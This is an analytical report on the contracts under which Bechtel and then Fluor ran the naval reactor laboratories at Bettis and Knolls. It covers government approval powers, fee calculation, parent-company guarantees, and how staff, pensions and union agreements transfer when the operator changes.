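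The same clause gave Naval Reactors access to the laboratories' staff, audits and "critiques", the programme's word for reviews of things that have gone wrong. Bechtel had to report promptly on technical problems, important personnel matters, lawsuits and questions from the press. Bechtel thus accepted in writing something close to the right Rickover had claimed, as a customer, to question anyone who worked for a contractor.

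The long-term work plan gave Naval Reactors control over what the laboratories would do next. The government set objectives for each field, and Bechtel had to turn them into a detailed seven-year plan, which the contracting officer reviewed and approved. Bechtel updated the plan every year. Naval Reactors then assessed the company's results and used the assessments to decide its future work and budget, and whether to extend the contract.

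Bechtel's first operating period lasted only four years and eight months, so the plan extended past the date when the company might have to leave. This helps when the operator changes, because the next one can start from a plan the government has already approved. But an operator near the end of its contract has less reason to plan well, because a competitor may carry out the work.

### Money and staff numbers

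Bechtel agreed to stay within Naval Reactors' financial plans, which could limit capital purchases, training, travel, overtime and the number of people at each laboratory. A new operator takes over a workforce that it can't expand on its own.

A general clause in the U.S. Department of Energy's *Award/Contract*, a September 2019 change to Fluor's contract, lets the department set and change ceilings on costs and commitments through its financial plans and requires Fluor to comply. The department can also increase the money committed to the contract by writing to Fluor, but it needs Fluor's agreement to reduce that amount.

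The government normally owes Fluor no more for its costs than it has committed. If the remaining money will cover only existing debts, Fluor must tell the department and stop spending. Unless the two sides agree otherwise, the work then counts as terminated for the government's convenience. Naval Reactors could in theory close a laboratory by committing no more money, but that would hurt the fleet more than the company. The ceilings on particular items are more useful to Naval Reactors from day to day.

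Under the 2008 contract, the government did not have to pay for spending if Bechtel had knowingly avoided getting a required approval, unless the government approved it afterwards. Bechtel's fee for the first contract year was about $5.6 million, on an estimated cost of $487 million, so an unapproved purchase worth 1 per cent of that budget could have cost the company most of its fee.

Bechtel had to use as few consultants as possible and could hire one only in exceptional cases, with the contracting officer's prior written approval. The rule was probably meant to save money, but it also helps when a new company takes over, because the laboratory's own engineers normally stay and work for that company, while a consultant's knowledge may be lost when the assignment ends.

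The government approved even very small matters. Before taking over in 2018, Fluor proposed terms for its long-service awards on 10 August, and the field office approved the cost per employee on 4 September. The Department of Energy recorded that approval in the contract, along with a limit of $250,000 a year for the whole scheme.

The same contract change shows that Naval Reactors also controlled when Fluor took over. On 28 September 2018 the department committed about $261.8 million for Fluor's first weeks of operation. Fluor could spend the money only from 1 October, and only once the contracting officer had approved its notice that it was ready. Refusing approval would have been awkward, because the government would have had to extend Bechtel's contracts, which ended on 30 September.

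### Who can change the terms

The 2008 contract named six officials who could change it. Only they could waive a requirement or accept work that failed to meet one. Any change needed a formal written order, and Bechtel had to pay for any change it made without one. The company also acknowledged that neither side had made any informal commitments.

In 2009, a Naval Reactors engineer could still direct the technical work at Knolls, but if the engineer asked for something outside the contract, Bechtel needed a contracting officer's order before it could count on payment. This was stricter than the way Rickover worked during the war, when manufacturers would start a job on his word.

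Two of the six officials on the 2008 list, M. J. Brott and M. Z. Pastor, almost certainly appear again in Fluor's papers. Matthew J. Brott was the contracting officer for the 2018 award to Fluor, and Marie T. Z. Pastor signed the September 2019 change. So at least some of the officials who enforced the terms under Fluor had already done so under Bechtel. That probably helped Naval Reactors more than any particular clause, because an official who has spent ten years applying an approval rule knows the laboratories' normal requests well enough to recognise an unusual one.

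### Information, publication and outside contacts

Bechtel could use information from the laboratories only for work under the contract, unless the contract allowed another use or the contracting officer approved one. This rule covered both information the government supplied and information the company developed itself.

The publication rule required Bechtel to submit any material about the work at least eight weeks before printing or releasing it. The rule covered data, photographs, advertising and even material that would circulate only inside the company. If a court demanded such material, Bechtel had to notify the government and get its agreement before handing anything over. It also had to impose the same terms on its subcontractors.

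The duty to ask for approval lasted twenty years from the date the government issued the contract, so Bechtel's duty runs until September 2028, almost ten years after it lost the laboratories. The longer a company runs the laboratories, the less of the restriction remains when it leaves. A company that the government removed after two years would have eighteen years left. The government keeps the right of approval, so Fluor has no say over what Bechtel publishes about its time at Bettis and Knolls.

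Under the 2008 contract, Bechtel also accepted Naval Reactors as the single point of contact with state, local and other federal agencies on all laboratory operations. In 1948 General Electric had dealt separately with the Navy and the Atomic Energy Commission, which wanted different things from Knolls. The 2008 terms gave an operator much less chance to look for a more sympathetic agency.

Despite the restriction, the parent company, Bechtel, could still speak on other subjects and talk to the Department of Energy about its other contracts. A separate clause barred it from using the contract's money to influence Congress, except through certain communications with members, but did not cover money the parent earned elsewhere.

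### What the parent company promises

The government owns the sites and reimburses the costs, so the operator has few assets. Without a parent guarantee, a successful claim against Bechtel Marine Propulsion Corporation might have recovered little more than the company's fees. The 2008 contract was therefore not binding until the parent companies had guaranteed the operator's performance in a form that satisfied the department.

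Bechtel also had to name one person above the operator who was accountable for the operator's performance and whom the government could contact about problems. It named the chairman of Bechtel National, another company in the group. This clause gave the government a recognised way to do what Rickover had done in 1949, when he went over Charles Weaver's head to Westinghouse's senior vice-president.

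Fluor's contract has a longer version of the clause, which also lets the Department of Energy contact any member of the corporate board that oversees the operator. The accountable official, Tom D'Agostino at the time of the award, has "sole" authority and accountability within the parent company for the operator's performance, and should also sign the guarantee.

When the operator changes, the new parent company gives its own guarantee and names its own official. The old guarantee does not transfer to the new parent, and its wording would determine how far the departing parent remains responsible for earlier mistakes.

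Fluor also needs the contracting officer's written approval to replace Fluor Marine Propulsion as the company doing the work. Like the 1998 limit on share transfers at Bettis, this requirement would not obviously stop another corporation from buying the parent company. Fluor is publicly traded and Bechtel is not, so such a purchase is more realistic now than it was before 2018.

### Working with the other contractors

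Bechtel had to cooperate with the programme's suppliers and shipyards, and the 2008 contract named one partner, Bechtel Plant Machinery, which buys the reactor components. The laboratories had to accept transfers of work and money to and from that company, without the government paying two fees for the same job. They also had to give technical help when the government bought components, cores and fuel under other contracts.

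In 2008 this meant cooperation between two Bechtel companies. Fluor's contract has a clause with practically the same heading, but Fluor has to work with a company owned by Bechtel, the rival it had just defeated. In November 2018, a few weeks after Fluor took over, the Navy gave Bechtel Plant Machinery an $889.9 million component contract without a competition, according to HigherGov. With later additions, the contract could be worth about $3 billion. Defense Daily reported that the Navy was still buying components from the company with fiscal year 2023 shipbuilding money.

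Fluor's engineers have no commercial reason to hide faults in Bechtel's components. They could have a reason to exaggerate them, so here too Naval Reactors has to judge the technical argument for itself. The cooperation clause only stops the companies from refusing to deal with each other.

### Bechtel's terms and Fluor's

Bechtel's terms changed little while it ran the laboratories. In a copy of the contract that includes later changes, the October 2011 statement of work kept the 2008 wording on directions, work plans and unapproved spending. The clauses on budgets, consultants, direction and the parent's guarantee still had their original numbers and headings in October 2015 (U.S. Department of Energy, 2017).

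The 2018 contract has 62 special clauses, compared with 36 in 2008, so the numbers moved. The main subjects did not:

| Subject | Clause in 2008 | Clause in 2018 | Change in heading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budgets and staff numbers | H-3 | H-7 | None |
| Consultants | H-7 | H-13 | "Consultants" became "Consultant Agreements" |
| Direction of the work | H-15 | H-26 | None |
| Parent's guarantee | H-16 | H-39 | "Guarantee of Performance" became "Performance Guarantee Agreement" |
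| Private use of information | H-22 | H-46 | None |
| Publication | H-23 | H-49 | None |
| Other programme contractors | H-24 | H-50 | "NR" spelled out as "Naval Reactors" |
| Accountable official | H-26 | H-52 | Board of directors added |
| Separate company for the operator | None | H-56 | New clause |

The clauses may be worded differently even where their headings match. For example, Fluor might have to wait eight weeks or twelve for approval of a publication. The evidence that the terms match is stronger for money, because the budget clauses in both contracts refer to the same general clause on the obligation of funds.

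The headings also suggest where each clause came from. In 2018 the clauses on the guarantee, the accountable official and the separate company had numbers such as DOE-H-2016, which identify the Department of Energy's standard clauses, dated October 2014. The clauses on direction, budgets, consultants, information, publication and other programme contractors had no such numbers and were probably Naval Reactors' own terms, which it carried over from the Bechtel contract.

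If so, the department supplied most of the rules about the parent company, and Naval Reactors supplied most of the rules about the work. Naval Reactors could adopt the department's standard terms on ownership and still keep the closer control it was used to.

The contract attachments also stayed similar. A list of attachments from the U.S. Department of Energy (2009) begins with the laboratories' key managers, a special bank account, the department-wide rules that applied to the laboratories, and a commitment letter. According to NNSA, the attachments to Fluor's contract begin with the same four subjects in the same order, followed by the parent company's guarantee.

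The list of applicable rules lets the department update the operator's duties without rewriting the main contract. Just before the 2018 changeover, the department added a newer directive on emergency management and one on technical security, and removed a manual on telecommunications security.

### Which powers date from the founders' time?

NNSA's public list of the laboratories' contracts starts in 2008. Other records of earlier contracts suggest that the present terms accumulated over several decades.

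The contracts have provided for annual agreement on the budget since Westinghouse's first full contract in 1949. Naval Reactors' technical direction is almost as old, but it was incomplete at first because Westinghouse's contract let Argonne National Laboratory approve the company's drawings. By 1999, Bechtel Bettis described the naval work as under the programme's sole technical direction.

The parent company's guarantee came later because General Electric and Westinghouse signed the founding contracts themselves, which gave the government a claim on the whole corporation. A guarantee became useful once a small subsidiary held the contract. The government required one in the 1998 competition for Bettis. It is unclear whether Martin Marietta gave one for KAPL, Inc. in 1993.

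The government became stricter about overhead. Westinghouse's draft contract of 1949 allowed 5.1 per cent for general and administrative expenses. Under the 2008 contract, Bechtel could not charge the government for its corporate administration. If its headquarters billed the laboratories directly for a particular service, the contracting officer had to approve any item above $50,000.

The ban on private use of information may be old too. An undated contract in the NRC's files, for work with a technical standards committee, lists "Private Use of Information and Data" among its general provisions. The Atomic Energy Commission and its successors may have used a standard clause of that name. But the contract did not involve Bettis or Knolls, so it is only weak evidence that General Electric and Westinghouse accepted the same restriction.

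### If the parent company wants a laboratory's method

Suppose in 2012 engineers at Knolls had found a better way to predict cracks in steam pipes, and Bechtel wanted to use it in the civilian power stations it built.

Bechtel's power station business would have had trouble learning the method's details, because Policy 106 kept its staff out of the laboratories' technical work unless a general manager invited them in. Even if the general manager of Knolls invited them, the ban on private use still applied, and Bechtel needed the contracting officer's approval to use the method in a civilian plant.

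The clause set no test or deadline for that decision. The contracting officer would presumably have asked Naval Reactors' engineers whether the method revealed anything about a submarine reactor. A separate clause protected sensitive but unclassified naval nuclear propulsion information, so permission for private use might not have been enough.

Bechtel might also have wanted engineers at Knolls to adapt the method to a civilian plant. The statement of work allowed the laboratories, with government approval, to work for federal agencies and other Department of Energy contractors, and any payments went to the government. It did not provide for work for commercial customers, so Bechtel would have had to do the adaptation elsewhere, with its own staff and money.

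If Bechtel had permission to use the method and wanted to advertise where it came from, it needed another approval, at least eight weeks in advance. The publication clause specifically covered promotional material that linked a company's products to its work on naval propulsion.

If Bechtel had never got approval and had lost the laboratories in 2018, the method would have stayed at Knolls, where Fluor's engineers could have gone on using it for the Navy. Fluor would have needed its own approval to use the method commercially, if its clause on private use matches Bechtel's.

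It is less certain whether Bechtel may use the information privately after 2018. The contract extends the publication rule past its own end, but it doesn't do the same for the ban on private use. On the stricter reading, the ban still applies, because Bechtel could use the information only for work under the contract, and that work is over. Bechtel could argue that the ban ended with the contract because nothing in the contract extends it. Security law would still protect anything classified, but a general method for predicting cracks might not be classified.

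It is hard to find out whether a laboratory method is being used in civilian work, because an engineer who moves from Knolls to a power station project takes the method along without copying a document. Bechtel's management had to tell the contracting officer before moving laboratory staff to other parts of the company, which gave some warning. But someone in the government would still have to recognise a Knolls method in a set of civilian pipe calculations.

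### What the contract can't supply

A contracting officer with no engineering training could use many of these powers. The officer can refuse a consultant, block an advertisement, reject a $60,000 bill from the parent's headquarters or call the accountable official. These powers come almost entirely from the contract, and they work as well against Fluor as against Bechtel.

The contracting officer's signature gives legal force to the approval of a seven-year work plan, but the power to refuse a plan is useful only if someone in the government can tell a bad plan from a good one. The government needs the same expertise to review technical procedures, assess performance and decide whether to accept work that falls short of a requirement. For these judgments, Naval Reactors relies on its own engineers, including the headquarters staff who review the designs.

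Naval Reactors also gets legal authority from Executive Order 12344 and related statutes, which stay in force when a contract ends. NNSA reads them as covering even the selection and training of personnel. They establish which part of the government is in charge, while the company's detailed duties, such as submitting a work plan, come from the contract it signs.

Without its engineers, Naval Reactors could still use its contracting officers to stop payments and hold up press releases, but it would have to rely on the operator to judge whether a reactor core was ready for a submarine.

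## How is the operator paid, and what leverage does the fee give?

The government reimburses the operator's costs and adds a fixed fee, which the two sides agree on each year. On the Department of Energy contract, Fluor's fee for its first year was $5.3 million, about 0.3 per cent of the department's estimate of average yearly costs. A fee that small gives Naval Reactors little leverage over the company. Naval Reactors has more financial leverage when it refuses to reimburse a cost, and the most when it decides whether to keep the company.

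### What a fixed fee rewards

Under a cost-plus-fixed-fee contract, the government reimburses the company for costs allowed by the contract and federal purchasing rules, and pays it a fee that does not change with those costs. According to SamSearch's *FAR 16.306—Cost-plus-fixed-fee contracts*, a summary of the federal rule, agencies often use this form for research when nobody can estimate the work precisely enough to agree on a fixed price. It gives the company little reason to save money.

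Bechtel's fee for fiscal year 2013, the fifth year of its contract, was $7,429,475 on an estimated cost of $1,025,068,000. Bechtel would have earned the same fee if the work had cost $20 million less, or $20 million more with Naval Reactors' approval. The government would have kept all of any savings. Naval Reactors therefore has to control costs through its budget ceilings and approvals.

### The yearly calculation

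Clause H-12 of Bechtel's contract set out the calculation in three steps. Fluor's clause H-21 has the same title.

1. The operator and the contracting officer agree on a fee base, which is an estimate of the year's costs with some items left out. If they can't agree, the contracting officer decides and the operator can appeal.
2. The Department of Energy's fee schedule for research and development gives the maximum fee for that base.
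3. The contracting officer multiplies the maximum by the fee discount factor, the percentage of the maximum that the company offered to accept when it bid. Bechtel offered 82.5 per cent and Fluor offered 50 per cent.

The schedule is in the department's rule *970.1504-1-6 Calculating fixed fee*. It works like income tax brackets in reverse, because each additional slice of the budget earns a lower rate:

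| Fee base | Maximum fee | Share of the base | Rate on the next slice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $84,238 | 8.42% | 7.00% |
| $10 million | $671,716 | 6.72% | 5.71% |
| $100 million | $4,006,228 | 4.01% | 1.69% |
| $300 million | $6,083,734 | 2.03% | 0.58% |
| $500 million | $7,172,264 | 1.43% | 0.50% |

Federal law also caps the fee for research under this kind of contract at 15 per cent of the estimated cost (Code of Federal Regulations, 2014). For Bechtel's fifth year the cap would have been about $154 million, so only the department's schedule limited the fee in practice.

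The published contract gives Bechtel's fee but not its fee base. Dividing the fifth-year fee of $7,429,475 by 0.825 gives a maximum of $9,005,424, which is $1,833,160 more than the maximum for a $500 million base. At a rate of 0.5 per cent, that difference represents another $367 million of costs, so the fee base was about $867 million. Bechtel's fee was about 0.72 per cent of the estimated cost. Fluor did not run the laboratories that year, but its 50 per cent factor would have given a fee of about $4.5 million from the same maximum.

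The same arithmetic gives a fee base for each year from 2009 to 2016, using the costs and fees that the Department of Energy listed in October 2015:

| Fiscal year | Estimated cost | Bechtel's fee | Fee as share of cost | Implied fee base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 (eight months) | $487 million | $5.56 million | 1.14% | $413 million |
| 2010 | $761 million | $6.99 million | 0.92% | $760 million |
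| 2011 | $980 million | $7.27 million | 0.74% | $829 million |
| 2012 | $1,043 million | $6.99 million | 0.67% | $761 million |
| 2013 | $1,025 million | $7.43 million | 0.72% | $867 million |
| 2014 | $934 million | $7.70 million | 0.82% | $933 million |
| 2015 | $964 million | $7.82 million | 0.81% | $962 million |
| 2016 (provisional) | $978 million | $7.85 million | 0.80% | $968 million |

In 2012 the estimated cost rose by $64 million, but Bechtel's fee fell by about $280,000. The most likely reason is that more of that year's spending was on items outside the fee base. Under the department's current rules, *Subpart 970.15—Contracting by Negotiation* (2024), the base leaves out land, buildings, nuclear materials, at least a fifth of subcontract costs, and the cost of redoing work the operator got wrong. Bechtel's contract used an earlier version of these rules. In four of the eight years,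 the implied base almost equals the estimated cost, so the department may not have prepared its estimates the same way every year.

Combining the laboratories in 2008 probably lowered the maximum fee, because H-12 allowed only one fee base for both. If the base for 2013 had been split equally between two contracts, the fee schedule would have allowed about $13.7 million in total instead of $9.0 million. The two earlier contracts may not have used this schedule, so the actual saving is uncertain.

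### What Fluor has earned

Fluor's fee was $5,315,107 for fiscal year 2019 and $5,159,304 for 2020, according to the Department of Energy. Both exceed the $4.5 million in the illustration because the fee base had grown, to about $1.19 billion in 2019 and $1.13 billion in 2020. At Bechtel's factor, the fees on the same bases would have been $8.8 million and $8.5 million.

Fluor's lower factor therefore saved the government about $3.4 million a year, or 0.2 per cent of the $1.7 billion average estimate. A company that could run the laboratories for 0.2 per cent less would have saved just as much. Because the government reimburses costs, the fee was the firmest price a bidder could offer, but it was a very small part of what the government would pay.

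In their "annual fee negotiations", the operator and the Department of Energy can negotiate only the fee base, because the schedule and the discount factor are already fixed. If Fluor persuaded the contracting officer to add $100 million to the base, its fee would rise by $250,000, so it has little reason to inflate its budget for the sake of the fee.

NNSA supplies contract changes that only add money on request, and Fluor's fees since 2020 do not seem to be public.

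### The fee on the Navy contract

All these figures cover only the Department of Energy contract. ExchangeMonitor and Defense Daily report that the Navy contract also pays a fixed fee on top of costs, but the public announcements give only a total for each change, without listing the fee separately. The Navy's options for fiscal year 2025, for example, came to $1,396,995,054.

If the Navy paid Fluor 0.3 per cent, the fee on those options would be about $4 million. But the Navy does not have to follow the Department of Energy's schedule and may pay a higher rate. The only public fee that seems to cover both contracts is the $79 million over ten years that Bechtel bid for Bettis in 1998. That figure is too old, and covers too little of the present work, to show what the Navy pays now.

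### What the government can withhold

At many Department of Energy laboratories, the operator has to earn some or all of its fee. Officials score its work each year and pay it part of an available sum, called an award fee when the scoring depends on judgement. In fiscal year 2004, the operator of the National Renewable Energy Laboratory could earn up to an estimated $5.41 million on a fee base of $203 million. Fluor's fixed fee in 2019 was slightly smaller, on a fee base about six times as large.

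The department can offer these companies a larger fee because they may lose it. Under the current rules for incentive fees, the department multiplies the figure in the fee schedule by a factor for the difficulty and importance of the work, then adjusts the result for the circumstances. In the department's example, this raises the maximum fee on $15 million of research from $957,250 to $1,220,494. Bechtel's fee clause did not include this multiplier.

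Naval Reactors has no yearly bonus to withhold from Fluor. It relies instead on its performance assessments, which under the 2008 contract counted towards the operator's future work, budget and extension. Fluor's contract also has a clause on evaluating performance and using the option to extend.

Cutting the laboratories' budget would be a weak way to punish the operator. If Naval Reactors responded to poor work by removing $200 million from the fee base, Fluor would lose $500,000 in fee and the fleet would lose $200 million worth of engineering. When different companies ran Bettis and Knolls, Naval Reactors could in principle have moved a project, and the fee on it, to the other company. Since 2009, the two laboratories have shared an operator, so moving a project between them does not change who earns the fee.

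The decision to extend the contract was worth more to Fluor, which stood to earn about $26 million from a second five years at its rate for 2019 and 2020. But the contract let the government make that choice only once, and it has already done so. The remaining incentive of this kind is the competition for the contract after September 2028, in which Fluor's record could count for or against it.

Naval Reactors can act faster when a particular cost is improper. Under the 2008 contract, Bechtel had to repay a disallowed cost within 15 days of the contracting officer's written decision, and if it did not, the officer could take the money from its fee. The fee is so small that a disallowed cost of $5.3 million, about 0.3 per cent of an average year's budget, would cancel Fluor's entire fee for 2019. Naval Reactors cannot use this power when the operator does mediocre work at an allowable cost.

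The contracting officer could also cut Bechtel's fee after certain environmental failures or failures to protect classified information. The department's standard clause allows similar cuts for worker safety failures, but Bechtel's contract excluded those because a 2002 law exempts naval reactor facilities from the department's worker safety regulations. Fluor's contract includes the same standard clause, though its exceptions may differ.

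Under Bechtel, Naval Reactors approved the bonuses of the laboratories' general managers, which put pressure on them without changing what the company earned.

### Why keep a fixed fee?

Naval Reactors does not seem to have explained why it uses a fixed fee. A bonus would probably add little to its control over daily work, because it can already tell the operator what to do. A bonus for meeting a test date would also give the operator a reason to play down problems that could delay the test, and Naval Reactors chose Bechtel in 1998 largely because it expected honest technical advice.

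The case for an award fee is that Naval Reactors has few penalties between complaining to the parent company and replacing the operator. With an award fee, it could pay the operator less for a year of poor management, even if no rule was broken. Officials would have to choose measures and score the results, though Naval Reactors already assesses the operator's performance.

Under the 2024 rules, incentive fees are the normal arrangement for the department's laboratories, and a fixed fee needs advance approval from the senior procurement executive or a delegate. If those rules still apply to the next contract in 2028, Naval Reactors will presumably need that approval to keep the present system.

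### Why companies bid for so little

The companies explained their motives most clearly in the founding years, when Westinghouse hoped that naval work would lead to a civilian market and General Electric complained that the submarine reactor made no profit. Neither Bechtel nor Fluor seems to have said publicly why a fee of a few million dollars was worth competing for.

One reason may be that the operator needs very little capital. Under the contract, the government owns the sites and advances the money for the work through a special bank account. Fluor's fee is tiny compared with the laboratories' spending, but it could still be a good return on the little that Fluor has to invest. Similarly, the department's rules on incentive fees let officials consider a higher fee when a company has to use its own facilities or money.

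The fee is not all profit. Under the 2008 contract, the parent company had to pay for most of its own supervision of the laboratories, and its guarantee exposed it to losses that could exceed the fee.

A laboratory contract can also help a company win other work. Fluor cited its earlier changeovers in its 2018 bid, and it can cite its work at the naval laboratories in future bids. This benefit is probably worth more to companies that regularly compete for government sites.

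A contractor can also benefit by building up its own staff. The department's older guidance, in FindLaw's *General considerations and techniques for determining fixed fees*, refers to a contractor's ability to "expand a staff whose loyalties are primarily to the contractor". The naval laboratories offer less of this benefit than most, because Bechtel had to consult the contracting officer before moving people from the programme to its other businesses.

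The low fee may also help explain why so few companies bid in 2018. In 1998, when there were more bidders, the winning fee averaged $7.9 million a year for Bettis alone. The size of the Navy's fee could change this assessment, but if the total fee is too low to attract other bidders, Naval Reactors will find it harder to replace an operator that performs badly.

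## What happens to the staff when the operator changes?

As far as the public record shows, almost all the staff stay. On the day a new operator takes over, they get a new employer but keep their jobs, base pay and pension plans. The new parent company appoints a board of directors above the general manager, and little changes below that level. The government writes most of this into the contract, so the companies have little say in it.

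### Moving to the new employer

Under clause H-30 of Bechtel's 2008 contract, everyone Bechtel Bettis and KAPL, Inc. employed at the end of the handover was to become an employee of the new operator when it took responsibility for the work. The new operator had to offer them the same base pay and benefits. The clause did not protect subcontractors' staff, although the new operator had to take over the existing subcontracts.

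Bechtel already owned the company that employed the Bettis staff, so it could move them between subsidiaries. The Knolls staff worked for Lockheed Martin's subsidiary and needed individual offers. Under the transition plan that the Department of Energy attached to the contract, Bechtel would hand-deliver the first offer to Mike Quinn, the general manager, within 48 hours. The other key managers would get theirs in the first week and everyone else in the second. Staff would have two weeks to reply, leaving Bechtel about three months to fill any vacancies. In 2018, Fluor planned to make offers in the same order.

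Nobody received severance pay for the transfer, because the department considered the new jobs "substantially equivalent" to the old ones. The 2008 contract also ruled out severance for any employee with an offer from a replacement operator. An engineer who turned down Fluor's offer in 2018 would apparently have received none.

Bechtel stated in its bid that it had transferred 100 per cent of the Bettis workforce in two months in 1999. The two months match the time between GAO's ruling on the Westinghouse protest and the takeover, but Bechtel had good reason to round the percentage up. Neither Bechtel nor Fluor seems to have published how many people declined offers in 2009 or 2018.

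### Pensions and length of service

The laboratories' older pension plans base payments on years of service. If each operator had used its own corporate plan, an engineer with twenty years at Knolls could have had their years of service reset to zero at every changeover.

The 2008 contract made the new operator the sponsor of the existing benefit plans, or the company legally responsible for running them. The staff stayed in their plans and kept their length of service and unused leave. The Department of Energy also required the operator to keep any pension plan it paid for separate from plans that covered the parent company's other work, which makes the plan much easier to pass to the next operator.

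The contract also required Bechtel, when it left, to transfer the plans to its successor as the contracting officer directed. If there was no successor, Bechtel would remain the plans' sponsor, and the government would reimburse it for the cost of following the officer's directions. Fluor's contract has a clause on the same subject.

One of these plans has outlasted three operators. Fluor Marine Propulsion's *Form 5500* (2025), the annual return for 2024, covers a pension plan for "eligible Bettis employees and retirees" and gives the date 31 August 1998. The government had chosen Bechtel 18 days earlier, and Westinghouse left the following February. The plan was probably created to move the Bettis staff out of Westinghouse's corporate pension scheme before the changeover.

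In its *Management Plan* (2018), Fluor Marine Propulsion committed to adopting the existing pension arrangements and offered to look for ways to "free up mission-available funds" if the field office asked. The laboratories' pensions and engineering are paid for from the same government money, so a saving that helps Naval Reactors could leave the staff worse off.

Other Department of Energy sites treat service similarly. At the Y-12 weapons plant in Tennessee, CNS's *Pension Plan* (2024) counts some employees' service at the Oak Ridge sites under four earlier companies, going back to Union Carbide. The protection at Bettis and Knolls therefore seems to be the department's usual practice rather than something Naval Reactors invented.

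### Common pay and benefits

The 2008 contract promised the incumbent workforce its old terms, but Naval Reactors also wanted one pay and benefits programme for both laboratories. Until the government approved one, the terms depended on when a person was hired:

| | Incumbent workforce | People hired after the changeover |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits | Existing Bettis or Knolls package | Knolls package for new employees, at every site |
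| Length of service | Carried over | Counted from the first day with the new operator |

From February 2009, two engineers doing the same job at Bettis could have different benefits, because the newer hire had a package designed for Knolls.

Bechtel had to submit a plan for the common programme within twelve months of taking over. It is not public whether Bechtel met that deadline, but the written terms took much longer to merge. The Department of Energy's *Contract No. DE-NR0000031* (2014) still listed separate human resources appendices for Bettis and Knolls in October 2014, while Fluor's contract of July 2018 had a single appendix for both. The two appendices may have shared many terms by 2014, so the terms could have merged in practice before the contract showed it.

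The Bettis pension plan was still separate in 2024, fifteen years after the laboratories came under one employer. The 2008 contract let incumbent staff stay in their existing plans, so the "common" programme had to leave out one of the most valuable benefits for long-serving staff.

The contract guaranteed existing employees' pay for at least the first year, and their benefits until the government approved the common programme. After that, the government could press for lower costs. Every two years the operator had to compare the value of its benefits with the value of those at companies the contracting officer had approved. If the laboratories' benefits were worth over 5 per cent more than the average package, the operator had to propose a correction and carry it out within two years of approval. The contracting officer also had to approve the pay of each employee who earned more than $115,000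 a year.

### Managers from inside the programme

Clause H-21 of the 2008 contract required Bechtel to recruit and develop people at entry level, with the aim of filling all key management posts "from within the Naval Reactors program". Bechtel could appoint an outsider to one of these posts only in exceptional cases and with the contracting officer's prior approval.

A Bettis manager could come from elsewhere in the programme, such as Knolls or Bechtel Plant Machinery. Another clause made such moves easier by letting people who changed employers within the programme keep their service dates for most benefits.

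Bechtel's bid shows how the management of Bettis and its Idaho site had changed since 1999:

| Managers in 2008 | Bettis | Idaho site |
|---|---|---|
| In the management team since 1999 | 5 | 2 |
| Promoted from within | 22 | 8 |
| Hired from outside | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 28 | 13 |

Most of the 1999 managers had left, but Bettis staff filled all but one of the vacant posts at their laboratory. The exception was someone from Bechtel with construction experience. In Idaho, outsiders filled three of the eleven vacancies, so the rule was less strict there in practice. These figures come from the company, but Naval Reactors had approved the outside appointments and could have caught a false count.

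It is harder to count how many senior managers left at each changeover, because the department's 2018 list of key personnel gives job titles without names. The 2009 list, judging by its title, probably does the same. The 2009 list ran to seven pages, and the 2018 list included jobs as junior as a technical manager in the internal audit group.

Both general managers stayed in 2009. In 2018 Fluor planned to keep Mr Lubinsky, Bechtel's general manager, and the other key managers, but the number who accepted its offers isn't in its plan. Bechtel named five of its own executives to the board above the managers in 2008, and Fluor brought in a new board in 2018.

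This limits what a government can fix by replacing the company. If Bettis performed badly because its managers were weak, a new operator would start by offering those same managers their jobs. Naval Reactors would then have to press the new company to remove them, and H-21 would steer the company towards replacements from the same programme.

### The unions

Unions represent some of the staff and bargain separately by site and trade. Bechtel Marine Propulsion Corporation's *Agreement* (2015) with the United Steelworkers and its *Agreement* (2015) with the guards' union both apply to Bettis. Both have sections on seniority, arbitration and "No Strike – No Lockout". Clauses of that last kind normally rule out strikes while the agreement lasts, which matters to Naval Reactors because a strike by the guards could disrupt the whole site.

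American labour law generally requires a company that hires most of its predecessor's workforce to bargain with the existing unions, but the company does not always have to accept their existing agreements. Fluor seems to have accepted them. Three days before Fluor took over, the Department of Energy changed the contract so that Fluor would fill union posts by the process in "the applicable collective bargaining agreement".

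Under the 2008 contract, Bechtel had to discuss its objectives with the contracting officer before negotiating with a union, and give notice before agreeing to anything that might change the government's costs. Any change to pensions or other benefits needed advance approval. The government could therefore reject terms that a union and Bechtel's negotiators had tentatively agreed on.

The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the federal agency that handles complaints between unions and employers, has records of at least five charges against Bechtel and Fluor:

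- **Knolls engineers against Bechtel.** In the NLRB's *03-CA-090812*, Local 147 of the International Federation of Professional and Technical Engineers accused the company of changing its contract without bargaining.
- **Knolls security officers against Bechtel.** Their union made the same accusation in the NLRB's *03-CA-095692*.
- **Idaho trades against Bechtel.** The Eastern Idaho Metal Trades Council accused the company of refusing to bargain in good faith, in the NLRB's *27-CA-021343*.
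- **Knolls engineers against Fluor.** Local 147 again alleged a change without bargaining, and also a refusal to supply information, in the NLRB's *03-CA-280015*.
- **A second charge against Fluor at Knolls.** The NLRB's *Fluor Marine Propulsion (FMP), Naval Nuclear Lab (NNL), Knolls Atomic Power Laboratory* (2023) records another charge about contract changes, filed on 13 March 2023. The board approved its withdrawal three weeks later.

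A charge is only an accusation, and the outcome of the first four is unclear. None of the records links a dispute to a changeover. Local 147 made much the same complaint against both Bechtel and Fluor, through the same lawyer, so the disagreement may have had more to do with how the laboratory bargains than with who owned the employer. But no charges involved General Electric or Lockheed Martin, so they cannot show whether relations were better under those companies.

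The Machinists' union also asked the NLRB to let it represent staff at Bechtel's Idaho operation (*27-RC-076944*). Another party, probably a rival union, intervened, which suggests that union representation there was still open to challenge under Bechtel.

These records come closest to a public statement from the staff, and each is a line or two long. It is not clear whether the staff ever went on strike over a change of operator, or how most of them felt about one.

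### What the staff gained and lost

The staff gained job security. Thousands of people have worked at Knolls, which has changed parent company four times since 1993, and since at least 2009 the contract has protected their jobs and years of service on the day of transfer. In many industries, a company that loses a contract lays off its staff, and the winner hires whom it likes.

In its bid, Bechtel cited low turnover as evidence that people were content, reporting that between 1.6 and 3.0 per cent of Bettis staff left voluntarily, including retirements, in each of the five years to 2007. At 3 per cent a year, a workforce of 2,956, the number in 1999, would lose about 440 people in five years, but according to the same bid Bettis hired 1,461 in that time. Part of the difference was growth, since the Idaho site alone gained 484 people under Bechtel, and in 2005 Bettis recruited heavily for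 a space reactor. Some people may also have left in ways that the company did not count as voluntary.

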